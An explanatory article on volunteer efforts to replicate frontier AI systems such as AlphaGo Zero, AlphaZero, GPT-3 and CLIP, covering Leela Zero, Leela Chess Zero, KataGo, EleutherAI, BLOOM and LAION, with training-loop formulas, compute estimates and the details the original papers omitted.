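# Volunteer replications of frontier AI results and their effects on the field

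## What was copied, what had been withheld, and what counts as a volunteer replication

Between 2017 and 2021, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published results from several frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable of their time. DeepMind's programs taught themselves to play Go and chess, while OpenAI's wrote fluent prose and matched pictures to descriptions. In each case the company withheld something outsiders needed to use or check the system, and outside groups set about rebuilding the system from the published papers. Some of these groups were hobbyists with gaming PCs, others were students, and one had time on a French national supercomputer.

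A replication is an independent attempt to reproduce a published AI result by training a new model. It is a volunteer replication if most of its contributors are unpaid or were not assigned to the work by their employer, regardless of who supplies the computers.

### Networks, weights and compute

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a board position, into an output, such as a suggested move. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are called weights, or parameters, and their count is a rough measure of the network's size. Training sets the weights. It starts with random values, then compares the network's output with the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating these two steps a great many times.

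Training a network produces a file of coefficients, called weights. For Leela Zero, the volunteer copy of a DeepMind Go program, this is a text file with a row of coefficients on each line. Anyone who has the file can run the network, study it or train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Compute means the amount of calculation a training run uses, or the machines that supply it. These machines are mostly GPUs, which are graphics chips on general sale, or TPUs, which Google designs for its own data centres.

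A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, give the usual formula. They cut a text x into tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁ to x_T and write its probability as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the model's estimate of the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The program writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

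### Why a paper alone is hard to check

A paper explains how a system was built, but a reader also needs the weights to run the finished system, the data to repeat the training exactly, and the code to avoid guessing at settings the paper leaves out. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found several such omissions when they rebuilt DeepMind's AlphaZero at Facebook for *ELF OpenGo*. DeepMind's description of AlphaZero did not give the size of the store of recent games from which the program learned, or the constant that balances exploring new moves against pursuing promising ones.

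Compute was the larger obstacle. Within days of DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto reported in *Zero performance* (2017), a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, that he had reconstructed the full network and that it needed about 9.3 seconds per move on one good consumer GPU. Assuming 200 moves per game, the 29 million training games DeepMind reported would take some 54 billion seconds, or about 1,700 years, on that GPU.

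Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, list the network's architecture among the things DeepMind withheld. That seems too strong for AlphaGo Zero, given how quickly Pascutto rebuilt the architecture. But they are right that source code and final weights would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude.

If DeepMind had released AlphaGo Zero's weights, outsiders could have confirmed that the program played as well as claimed, but not how it had learned to. DeepMind's most interesting claim was that it had learned without any human games, and testing that required repeating the training. Tanksley and Wunsch similarly argue that confirming a result without shared code is harder and more valuable.

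Publication rules still allow companies to withhold their code. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks only for some reasonable way to reproduce or verify a result, according to its author checklist, which *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reprints. Access to a model on the company's own servers can be enough.

### What the companies published and what they kept

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero followed in December and extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. DeepMind described the algorithms but did not release the code or weights. In October 2026, the textbook *Learning to Play* still listed the code as unpublished. Researchers who want to compare a new method with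 AlphaZero therefore use someone else's reimplementation. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a version called Pgx.

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the dataset, the training code and the full model for fear of misuse, and release only a much smaller version. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision unusual in a field that normally shared its trained models. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit their number and gain time for discussion. In May 2019 it moved to a staged release, publishing a version with 345 million parameters and giving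 the larger ones only to selected partners.

OpenAI stopped releasing weights with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Instead, OpenAI (2020) offered access through an API, which let customers send text to the company's servers and receive text back. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the service opened as a free two-month private trial, with sales to follow. OpenAI wanted the revenue, and argued that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model. It also pointed out that a company can cut off API customers who abuse the model, but can't take back weights after releasing them.

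OpenAI reversed the pattern with CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a caption fits an image and can therefore sort pictures into categories without training on labelled examples of them. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP raised the best accuracy for that kind of sorting from 11.5 to 76.2 per cent. OpenAI released the weights but, as *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) points out, withheld the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the model. Outsiders could use CLIP, but they could neither inspect its training data nor train a rival on equal terms. LAION, the volunteer group behind *LAION-5B*, therefore first had to rebuild a dataset.

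### Rewriting, retraining, matching and releasing

People use the word replication for four different achievements, and a project can manage one of them without the others.

Rewriting the code yields software that could train the model if someone supplied the data and the compute. One example is AlphaZero General, a course project described in *Learning to Play*, which a student can understand in an afternoon and run on modest machines. OpenCLIP, an open rewrite of CLIP's training software, allowed a rare test of the code alone, because its developers could train a model on a public set of 15 million images that OpenAI had also used. Their model classified 32.7 per cent of ImageNet correctly, against 31.3 per cent for OpenAI's. The new code therefore worked about as well as the original, but the result left open whether anyone could reproduce the full CLIP, whose 400 million training pairs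 remained private.

Strict replication means training a new model by the same recipe, and this is the expensive part. Replications vary a good deal in how closely they follow the original. Tian and colleagues kept largely to AlphaZero's published settings but generated their games on 2,000 GPUs, where DeepMind had used 5,000 TPUs. LAION had to find its own data. Its members took images and their descriptions from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and discarded every pair whose image and text scored too low for similarity. They kept just under 6 billion of some 50 billion images. LAION's copies are not a fully independent test of CLIP, because their training data was selected using one of OpenAI's own released CLIP models.

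BLOOM is a still looser replication, more of GPT-3's class of model than of GPT-3 itself. It has 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, but its makers wanted a multilingual model, so they trained it on 46 natural and 13 programming languages.

A claim that a replication matches the original's performance needs a stated measure. Elo ratings are a convenient measure for Go and chess. A player rated d points higher than an opponent is expected to score a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) in a match between them. An early ELF OpenGo model beat Leela Zero by 980 games to 18, a 98.2 per cent share that corresponds to a lead of about 700 Elo points.

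Language models have no such common scale. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) compared Meta's OPT-175B with GPT-3 on 16 standard tests, without giving either model worked examples, and found that the two performed about equally on ten. On the reading test MultiRC, they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score through OpenAI's API. They suspected that the two teams had run the test differently, but could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. Schuhmann and colleagues report that their CLIP replications "match or come close to" the originals across a range of tasks, which is a fair description, though how close they come depends on the task.

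Teams that replicate a result decide separately whether to release it. Tian and colleagues list several proprietary Go programs modeled on AlphaZero, whose owners kept them as closed as DeepMind kept its own. Meta published OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters but gave the one larger model only to researchers who applied for it. Even a released model may lack a procedure for reproducing it. Facebook released the weights of its early ELF OpenGo model, but the team had changed the code partway through training and conceded that the model was not reproducible. It later trained another from scratch with a documented procedure.

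### Degrees of volunteering

The main collaborations appear below, with two corporate replications for comparison.

| Project | Target | Start | Main output | Source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | AlphaGo Zero | Proposed October 2017 | Open Go program and weights | Volunteers' home computers |
| Leela Chess Zero | AlphaZero (chess) | Self-play from February 2018 | Open chess program and weights | Volunteers' home computers, some free cloud time |
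| EleutherAI | GPT-3 | July 2020 | The Pile (a text dataset); GPT-Neo, GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B | Machines donated by cloud companies and Google |
| BigScience | Models of GPT-3's class | May 2021 | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer |
| LAION | CLIP and its dataset | 2021 | LAION-400M and LAION-5B datasets; retrained CLIP models | German public supercomputer; Stability AI, a start-up |
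| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | AlphaZero (Go) | Early model by April 2018 | Open Go program and weights | 2,000 company GPUs |
| OPT (Meta, formerly Facebook) | GPT-3 | Published May 2022 | Models of up to 175 billion parameters | 992 company GPUs |

Leela Zero is the clearest case of volunteering, because the volunteers gave the labour, the compute and the electricity. Anyone with a PC and a reasonably recent graphics card could run a small program in the background that uploaded games. Its chess offshoot worked the same way. According to Leela Chess Zero (2018), even a weak machine producing 100 games a day was useful, since a thousand of them would produce 100,000. By the spring of 2018, when Lichess published the announcement *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero*, the program had played more than 4.6 million games on donated processor time.

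Volunteers at EleutherAI gave only their labour. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat server open to anyone, where participation was unpaid and most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. A large language model does not fit on a gaming PC, so the group relied on donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave and Google's TPU Research Cloud for machines. Even so, its largest model had only about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, though *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) presents it as the biggest of its type with public weights at the time. EleutherAI incorporated as a non-profit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff alongside a dozen or so regular volunteers, so the "volunteer" label fits its first two and a half years much better than its present.

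LAION combined volunteer work with institutional support from the beginning. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) credits the volunteers on LAION's chat server with a pivotal part in assembling the datasets, and thanks Stability AI and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany for computing resources. Many of the people who trained the models held university or institute posts.

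BLOOM is the hardest case to fit within the definition. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered with BigScience, the collaboration that built it, and hundreds contributed directly to its releases. But the project began with a French public grant of supercomputer time, and its founding members were the company Hugging Face and French language researchers. The model's documentation, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, lists the French government, Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations as funders, so many of the participants were drawing salaries. Some no doubt took part on their own initiative and others because it was their job, but the published lists of names do not separate them. BLOOM is better described as a publicly funded collaboration with a large volunteer element.

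ELF OpenGo and OPT do not count as volunteer replications, because company employees built them on company machines. They are useful for comparison because Facebook's engineers, like the volunteers, started with DeepMind's and OpenAI's papers but without the original weights. The engineers also had a paid team and a cluster they could reserve. ELF OpenGo's main training run took about 16 days on 2,000 GPUs, while Pascutto, planning his distributed effort in October 2017, expected perhaps ten people to join, or 80 with a lot of luck.

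## How Leela Zero split AlphaGo Zero's training among home computers

Most of the compute in AlphaGo Zero's training went into playing games, and machines can play separate games without exchanging data. Pascutto therefore designed Leela Zero so that volunteers' PCs played the games, while a central server collected them, trained new networks on them and published the strongest one.

### The training loop

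*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training loop that begins with a network of random weights. The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs, which are meaningless at first because the weights are random. The first output, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for a move to each of the 361 points and one for a pass. The second, v, estimates the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

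The program does not simply play the network's most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and stores the results in a tree of positions. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it arrives at a position the network has not yet evaluated. The program runs the network on that position and uses the resulting v to update the average score of every move along the path. At each position on the way down, it picks the move a with the highest value of

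Q(s, a) + c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average score of the simulations that went through the move. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move before any search, and N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum under the root counts the visits to all moves b in that position, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

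Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c_puct is 1.5. A move with a network probability of 0.4 and 60 visits gets an exploration bonus of about 0.10, while a move with a probability of 0.1 and 4 visits gets 0.30. The next simulation will try the second move unless the first move's average score is more than 0.2 higher. As visits increase, the bonuses shrink and the choice depends more on the average scores.

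After the simulations, the program converts the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π, and chooses its move from that list. Search made the fully trained network much stronger in DeepMind's tests, raising its rating from 3,055 Elo, when it played its own most probable move, to 5,185. Since π is usually better than p, the program can use π as the network's training target.

In self-play, the program plays both sides of a whole game in this way. For the first 30 moves, it picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that every legal move has some chance of being tried. After the game, each position becomes a training example made up of the position, the search probabilities π and the result z, which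 is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network output v = 0.8 and the player lost, the term is (−1.8)², or 3.24. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant, 0.0001 in DeepMind's runs, and it discourages the network from fitting the quirks of particular games. Each training step used 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.

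After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind's system tested the new network against the best one so far over 400 games. The new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of them, and the loop then began again with slightly better games. With a network of 20 blocks (small groups of layers), 4.9 million games in three days produced a program that won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The run of 29 million games used 40 blocks and took about 40 days.

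### What the volunteers' machines did

Leela Zero's README, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, calls the program "a fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero. One small difference is that its network takes 18 layers of input instead of DeepMind's 17. Pascutto added the extra layer because DeepMind's design made the edge of the board slightly easier for the network to detect when it was playing black.

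Volunteers ran a program called autogtp, which sent its data to the server after each game, and they could stop by closing the window. For every position, the training file recorded the stones on the board over the last eight turns, the side to move, the 362 search probabilities and the eventual winner. Each position took up a few kilobytes of text before compression.

Self-play can be split among home computers because each game depends only on the rules, the network's weights and some random numbers, so machines can play at the same time without communicating with each other. If one drops out, the project loses a single unfinished game. If one is slow, its games are still usable when they arrive, because training draws on hundreds of thousands of recent games. Training is much harder to divide, since each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. This is the main obstacle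 to training language models on scattered computers, because there is no game-playing stage to distribute.

Training therefore stayed centralized, which was feasible because it was a small part of the work. Pascutto calculated that one good consumer GPU could do 1,000 training steps on the full network in about 4.5 hours. DeepMind's longer run produced some 9,400 games for every 1,000 steps. At the playing speed behind his 1,700-year estimate, the same GPU would need about 200 days to play them. Playing the games would thus take roughly a thousand times as long as training, so volunteers could take on nearly all of the computation by playing them.

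The server decided which network to promote, but volunteers' machines also played the test matches, as a Go forum thread, *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, shows for one match in May 2018. To save games, the project replaced DeepMind's fixed 400-game match with a sequential test, which checks the score during the match and stops once the evidence is clear. A poor candidate could fail within a few dozen games. According to Leela Zero's FAQ, a new network needed 95 per cent confidence that it would win 55 per cent of its games, a lead of about 35 Elo points.

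### Was 1,700 years right?

Leela Zero's README repeats Pascutto's estimate that one ordinary machine would need 1,700 years to recompute AlphaGo Zero's weights. His arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the 40-block network, one model of graphics card and the October 2017 version of his software. For DeepMind's 20-block run, which used 4.9 million games and about half the computation per position, the same method gives roughly 145 years.

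Facebook's ELF OpenGo provides an independent check on the 1,700-year estimate. Its training used 2,000 GPUs for 16 days, or about 88 GPU-years, to play some 20 million games with a 20-block network. Scaling that up to 29 million games and 40 blocks gives around 250 GPU-years. Facebook's cards were faster than Pascutto's and its software used them much more fully, so 1,700 years looks fair for a hobbyist's PC in 2017 but perhaps seven times too high for well-tuned software on the next generation of cards.

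Members of the mailing list immediately looked for ways to reduce the computation required. Álvaro Begué suggested halving the network's blocks and width, which would cut it by a factor of about eight. Pascutto thought that 400 simulations per search would be enough, which would cut it by another factor of four. The project used a much smaller network than Begué had proposed, but it did not reduce the number of simulations. Its FAQ gives 3,200 per self-play move, twice DeepMind's figure.

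Far more people joined than Pascutto had hoped. In the spring of 2018, SHINE's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* reported that about 500 people connected each day and that the number online had never fallen below 200. Pascutto guessed that his project was still several hundred times slower than AlphaZero, which he said used about 5,000 special-purpose chips, "each worth about four high end graphics ...".

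On those figures, DeepMind had the equivalent of 20,000 graphics cards. If 200 to 500 volunteers had each run one high-end card around the clock, DeepMind's advantage would have been only 40 to 100 times. An advantage of "several hundred" times implies that the typical volunteer supplied well under one such card, which is plausible for home PCs that had older hardware and were also used for other things. AlphaZero's main Go run lasted about three days. At 300 times slower, it would have taken 900 days, or about two and a half years, and Leela Zero's run took a little over two years to level off. Some of that agreement is luck, because Leela Zero finished with a larger network than AlphaZero's and had outside help along the way.

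### From 8 channels to 256

Leela Zero published its first network on 10 November 2017. It had one block of 8 channels, where a channel is one number the network computes for each point on the board. By late April 2018 the best network had 15 blocks of 192 channels. The last network, dated 15 February 2021, had 40 blocks of 256 channels and about 47 million weights, which matches AlphaGo Zero's larger version.

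In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) estimates the computation needed to evaluate a position as the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels. By that rough rule, the last network needed about 41,000 times as much computation per position as the first. Starting small made sense because a small network can correct a beginner's mistakes and plays far more games per hour. The volunteers' earlier work remained useful when the project moved to a larger network because, as Pascutto had pointed out in October 2017, a project that keeps its old games can use them to train a bigger network.

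Four months into the run, Leela Zero was beating strong professionals, including national champions, on the Chinese platform Yike Weiqi, though SHINE noted that it also made some very amateurish mistakes. Wu found that bugs had slowed learning during the first 10 to 15 per cent of the run, so Leela Zero might otherwise have reached this level sooner. The bugs also make any rival program look especially efficient when compared with Leela Zero's early months.

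### ELF OpenGo and the independence of the volunteers' result

On 2 May 2018 Facebook released the weights of ELF OpenGo, which were much stronger than anything the volunteers had. In *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, Tian and Zitnick (2018) first claimed that it had won all 200 games against Leela Zero. After the Leela Zero team pointed out a problem, Facebook found that its set-up had given Leela Zero less thinking time than intended. With 50 seconds a move for both sides, ELF OpenGo won 198 games to 2.

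To make up for the lower speed of GPUs, Tian and colleagues ran 32 self-play processes on each one, so that it could evaluate up to 128 positions at once. But a single game then took about an hour, while the eight-GPU training machine finished a new network every 10 to 15 minutes. The team followed AlphaZero in dropping the 55 per cent test and sent each new network straight to self-play. When they trained two small networks for 12 hours, one with AlphaZero's procedure and one with AlphaGo Zero's, the first beat the second 100 to 0. They attribute the gap to the time lost to waiting in AlphaGo Zero's procedure. Leela Zero kept the test, but its volunteers could keep playing with the old network during a test match, so it probably lost less time.

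Facebook's main run trained a network with 20 blocks of 256 channels for 16 days, and the team estimated that it reached superhuman strength after nine. An earlier ELF OpenGo prototype, which Facebook released in May, played five games against each of four professionals, Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, who ranked between third and thirtieth in the world. The prototype won all 20 games using one GPU and 50 seconds a move, while the professionals had unlimited time and a bonus for winning. No human tested the final model, but it was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, so there is little reason to doubt that it was superhuman.

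The two programs used compatible networks, and within days someone had converted Facebook's weights to Leela Zero's format. The project cancelled a first trial match because the conversion was faulty. A working version then beat the volunteers' best network by 402 games to 29, according to 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns*. The project later used games played by ELF networks as training data at various points, and Wu thinks this probably made Leela Zero learn faster.

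Leela Zero's openings changed at about the same time. Its networks had often invaded the corner at the 3-3 point early in the game. That pattern fell to tenth place among the corner patterns in the games of a network from 20 or 21 May, and to twelfth in those of the next network. 361points could not tell whether ELF's games caused the change, and a self-taught program may well change its openings without them.

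Leela Zero's final strength still supports DeepMind's finding that a program can do without human games, because the ELF games it borrowed came from networks that also started from random play. But after the spring of 2018, the borrowed games meant that Leela Zero was no longer an independent test of how far AlphaGo Zero's method could go on volunteers' compute. Only the networks from before ELF's release provide independent evidence of that. They could beat professionals but lost about 98 per cent of their games to ELF OpenGo.

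Other groups were working on the same problem. Tian and colleagues judged Minigo and PhoenixGo to be about as strong as Leela Zero. Minigo is an open program published alongside Google's TensorFlow software, and PhoenixGo is from the Chinese company Tencent. PhoenixGo won a tournament between Go programs in Fuzhou in April 2018, and Leela Zero came third. Several teams reached similar strength from the same papers, so the evidence for DeepMind's method does not depend on any one team.

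### KataGo did it with 28 GPUs

All these programs followed DeepMind's method fairly closely and needed a lot of compute as a result. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, changed the method for his program KataGo. KataGo also begins with random play and uses no outside games, but its network predicts more things than DeepMind's did and receives some Go-specific information as input. It is more an improvement on AlphaZero than a strict replication.

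In 2019 KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and played 4.2 million games. Like Leela Zero's, its network grew during the run, from 6 blocks of 96 channels to 20 blocks of 256. The resulting network won 239 games of a 400-game match against ELF OpenGo's final model, with each side using 1,600 simulations a move, which put it about 69 Elo points ahead.

Wu estimates that his training run took 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the roughly 74 GPU-years, on the same type of GPU, that ELF OpenGo had used by the point at which Facebook took its final model. AlphaZero's main Go run used about 41 TPU-years, which must be converted before it can be compared with these figures. Pascutto's rule of thumb of four graphics cards per chip would make it some 160 card-years. Wu also didn't have AlphaZero to play against, so the comparison with DeepMind covers computation and provides little evidence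 about strength.

To find out which techniques produced the saving, Wu did shorter training runs of about two days, leaving out one technique each time. The full version reached 1,329 Elo on the scale he used for these runs. The table shows the rating reached without each technique after the same amount of self-play computation, and how many times longer training took to reach that rating than with the full version.

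| Technique removed | What it does | Elo without it | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the search length | Searches deeply on a quarter of the turns and quickly on the rest | 1,242 | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration with pruning | Gives unusual moves a minimum number of simulations, then removes the useless ones from the training data | 1,276 | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | Lets the network use information from the whole board at once | 1,153 | 1.60× |
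| Predicting the opponent's reply | Adds a second set of move probabilities to learn from | 1,255 | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | Adds the final owner of each point, and the margin of victory | 1,139 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs | Supplies facts such as which stones are open to capture | 1,168 | 1.55× |

The largest gain came from predicting ownership and score. In AlphaZero's method, a 200-move game provides a single bit of information about its outcome, win or loss, which doesn't indicate which part of the board was responsible. When the network must also predict who ends up with each point, its errors can be traced to specific parts of the board. Varying the search length also provides more results to learn from. Quick searches let the program finish more games, and it records training positions only from turns with a full search.

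The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short training runs understate the gains, several of which were still growing when he stopped, and he attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. He lacked the resources to rebuild Facebook's system to check. His estimate that KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero is rougher, since some of Leela Zero's data had disappeared from the web. It also leaves out the computation used to generate the ELF games, which if anything makes Leela Zero look more efficient than it was.

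### The volunteers move to KataGo

In December 2019 Pascutto announced that 500,000 games had gone by without a new network passing the test. *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020?* (Sigaty, 2019) relayed his message to a Go forum. In it, he said he lacked the time and energy for a second run. He had already lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one last time, and he suggested that volunteers look at SAI or KataGo. He planned to close the server at the end of January 2020, but three more networks passed within days, and the server stayed up until 15 February 2021.

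SAI, the more direct descendant, started from Leela Zero's code. Its developers trained a network to play with any komi, the bonus points white receives for moving second, whereas Leela Zero was trained only for 7.5. They ran their own volunteer effort from a server at Chieti-Pescara University in Italy.

Unlike Leela Zero, KataGo became strong on rented and sponsored machines before it turned to volunteers. Its third private run used about 46 GPUs for most of five months and ended in June 2020, more than 700 Elo points above the 2019 version and, by KataGo's own tests, well ahead of Leela Zero's best. Sponsorship covered most of the cost but ran out near the end, and Wu paid to extend the run slightly. In the forum thread *KataGo's final (for now) neural nets available*, he wrote that an individual could not realistically keep paying for a few dozen GPUs, and cited Leela Zero as the model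 for sharing the work.

KataGo's public run began on 28 November 2020 from the last private network. A month later, one contributor to *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* (2020) counted only about 20 users, but the run was producing a new strongest network every two or three days. Wu's method was more efficient, so a run could progress with far fewer people than Leela Zero had needed.

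KataGo's run was still going in the autumn of 2026. Its status page listed 1,520 contributors since the start and 106 million training games, more than three times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its longer run. In August the project had begun switching self-play to transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. Its developers found them stronger for the same compute. In the week the page covered, 62 people contributed about 408,000 games. In one week earlier that year, before the switch, 30 people had contributed 133,000.

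Those contributors supply very unequal shares of the games. The 15 most active accounts have produced about 63 per cent of the total, and in the week with 62 contributors a single account played 38 per cent. In April 2026 the run also began using a large network that an outside contributor and a company, ZhiziGo, had trained and given to the project, along with the extra games they had used to train it.

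## How Leela Chess Zero caught up with AlphaZero and Stockfish

Gary Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela or Lc0, on a forum for chess programmers on 9 January 2018, about five weeks after DeepMind posted its AlphaZero preprint. Linscott was a co-author of Stockfish, the program AlphaZero had just beaten. He had also built Fishtest, the distributed computing system Stockfish's developers use to test changes.

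Linscott's first attempt, a small Python program written with a colleague, played far too few games to make progress, he told the chess writer Albert Silver (*Leela Chess Zero*, 2018). Leela Zero showed that volunteers could supply the games. A user called benediamond had begun adding chess to Leela Zero's code, but the prototype didn't work. Linscott finished the prototype and wrote a new server and client.

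### Fitting a Go program to chess

The basic self-play loop stayed the same, and most of the changes concerned the board and the moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the chess version took its board representation and move-generation code from Stockfish. Leela's network has 1,858 move outputs, compared with Leela Zero's 362, because a chess move has both a starting square and a destination, and a pawn that reaches the last rank can become one of several pieces. Programmers can rotate or mirror Go positions to get extra training examples, but they can't do this in chess because pawns move in only one direction.

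The policy head, the part of the network that produces the move probabilities, needed a different number of layers for chess. Linscott called this change critical and said the preprint hadn't mentioned it. *A0 policy head ambiguity* (Shawul, 2019) reports that AlphaGo Zero reduced the board to 2 channels in the policy head, while Leela used 32.

Leela Chess Zero still used some settings from the Go program Leela Zero. In TalkChess' *Announcing lczero* (2018), a user asked why White had walked into an obvious checkmate in a training game. Linscott replied that each search had only 800 simulations and used Leela Zero's exploration constant, so it might never try a move that the network rated as unlikely. The network improved with training anyway, and by 15 January a new version had beaten the previous best by 49 games to 13, with 38 draws, a lead of about 131 Elo.

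By late April volunteers had contributed 8.2 million games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero. The network had 10 blocks of 128 channels and needed about an eighth as much computation as AlphaZero's. Silver rated it at about 2,700 Elo on a laptop with a fast graphics card, while Linscott put Stockfish at about 3,300. It solved only 41 of 100 easy tactical positions, while a weak program called Firefly solved 94, but it then won ten games in a row against Firefly. Its assessment of positions was evidently good enough to make up for poor calculation, which was unusual for a chess program.

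### From one win in 28 games to champion

In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), programs advance through divisions, and the best two meet in a 100-game final. Leela entered the lowest division in April 2018. It lost 25 of its 28 games, drew two, and won one when its opponent crashed. In August it won the same division with 14 wins, 12 draws and 2 losses. The following season it won three divisions in a row and reached the final against Stockfish.

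Stockfish won that final in February 2019 by 50.5 to 49.5. In game 65 Leela had a theoretically won endgame but moved its pieces aimlessly until the fifty-move rule made the game a draw. A win there would have tied the match. Leela won the next final, in May 2019, by 53.5 to 46.5, and took a second title in April 2020 by 52.5 to 47.5. It was still slow to finish games. *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* picks out seven openings from the 2020 match in which each program won with White. Leela's wins in those games took 134 moves on average, compared with 62 for Stockfish's.

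These scores partly reflect the hardware. Leela runs best on GPUs and Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, and there is no neutral way to equate amounts of the two. Without its graphics card, Silver's laptop ran Leela at barely a fifth of its usual performance.

### What the preprint left out

DeepMind published its full AlphaZero paper in *Science* on 6 December 2018, together with pseudocode, an outline of the program in simplified code. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists the differences its developers found, including these:

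| Setting | Leela until then | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of moves in training games | Whole game | First 15 moves by each side |
| Exploration constant c_puct | Fixed, 3.4 by default in play | Starts at 2.5 on Leela's scale and grows during a search |
| Assumed value of a move not yet tried | Based on the position before it | A loss |
| Recent games used for training | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
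| How often training produced a new network | Four times as often as AlphaZero | A quarter as often as Leela |

The random choice of moves seems to have done the most damage. Leela's developers applied it to every move, as the preprint described. Both sides therefore kept making random blunders in the endgame, and the network learned to overrate drawn positions because the opponent might still blunder. The developers later called this the main cause of Leela's weak endgames. The text of the *Science* paper repeated the preprint's description, and only the pseudocode showed that the randomness stopped after 15 moves.

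The exploration constant mattered more in long searches. If N is the number of simulations that have passed through a position, AlphaZero's rule on Leela's scale is

c(N) = 2.5 + 2 × ln((N + 19,652) / 19,652)

The exploration weight, c, grows with the number of simulations in a search. It is only about 2.6 after the 800 simulations of a training search but above 10 after a million, which pushes the search back towards moves it has explored little. When the weight was fixed, Leela tended to settle on one move in a long search and never switch.

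The developers immediately tried the new settings in Test30, a training run already under way. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) reports that they learned a lot but the network gained little strength. They concluded that AlphaZero's parameters were good and that their own workaround for a high exploration constant was bad. They also found that changes made in the middle of a run were hard to interpret. The immediate improvement that month came from cutting the learning rate on 19 December, a step the experiments had delayed. By then the project had gone almost six months without a better network for play, and the number of contributors had fallen.

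Test40, a new run started after the *Science* paper, was a better test of the settings DeepMind had disclosed, and it produced the network that won the title in May 2019. But the project had also added squeeze-and-excitation layers, which AlphaZero lacked, to adjust each channel using a summary of the whole board. The win therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from DeepMind's disclosures.

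The missing details delayed the volunteers but didn't stop them. Leela got through the lower divisions with a network that predated the *Science* paper. The delay was long because testing a guess about a setting could take weeks of training, and a bug could cause the same symptoms as a wrong guess. A working reference program would have let the developers tell bugs from wrong guesses. In 2018 they discovered that two of the network's inputs were not connected properly. When they released the fix, they warned in leela-chess' *Releases* that they did not expect it to cure the fluctuations in strength they were seeing.

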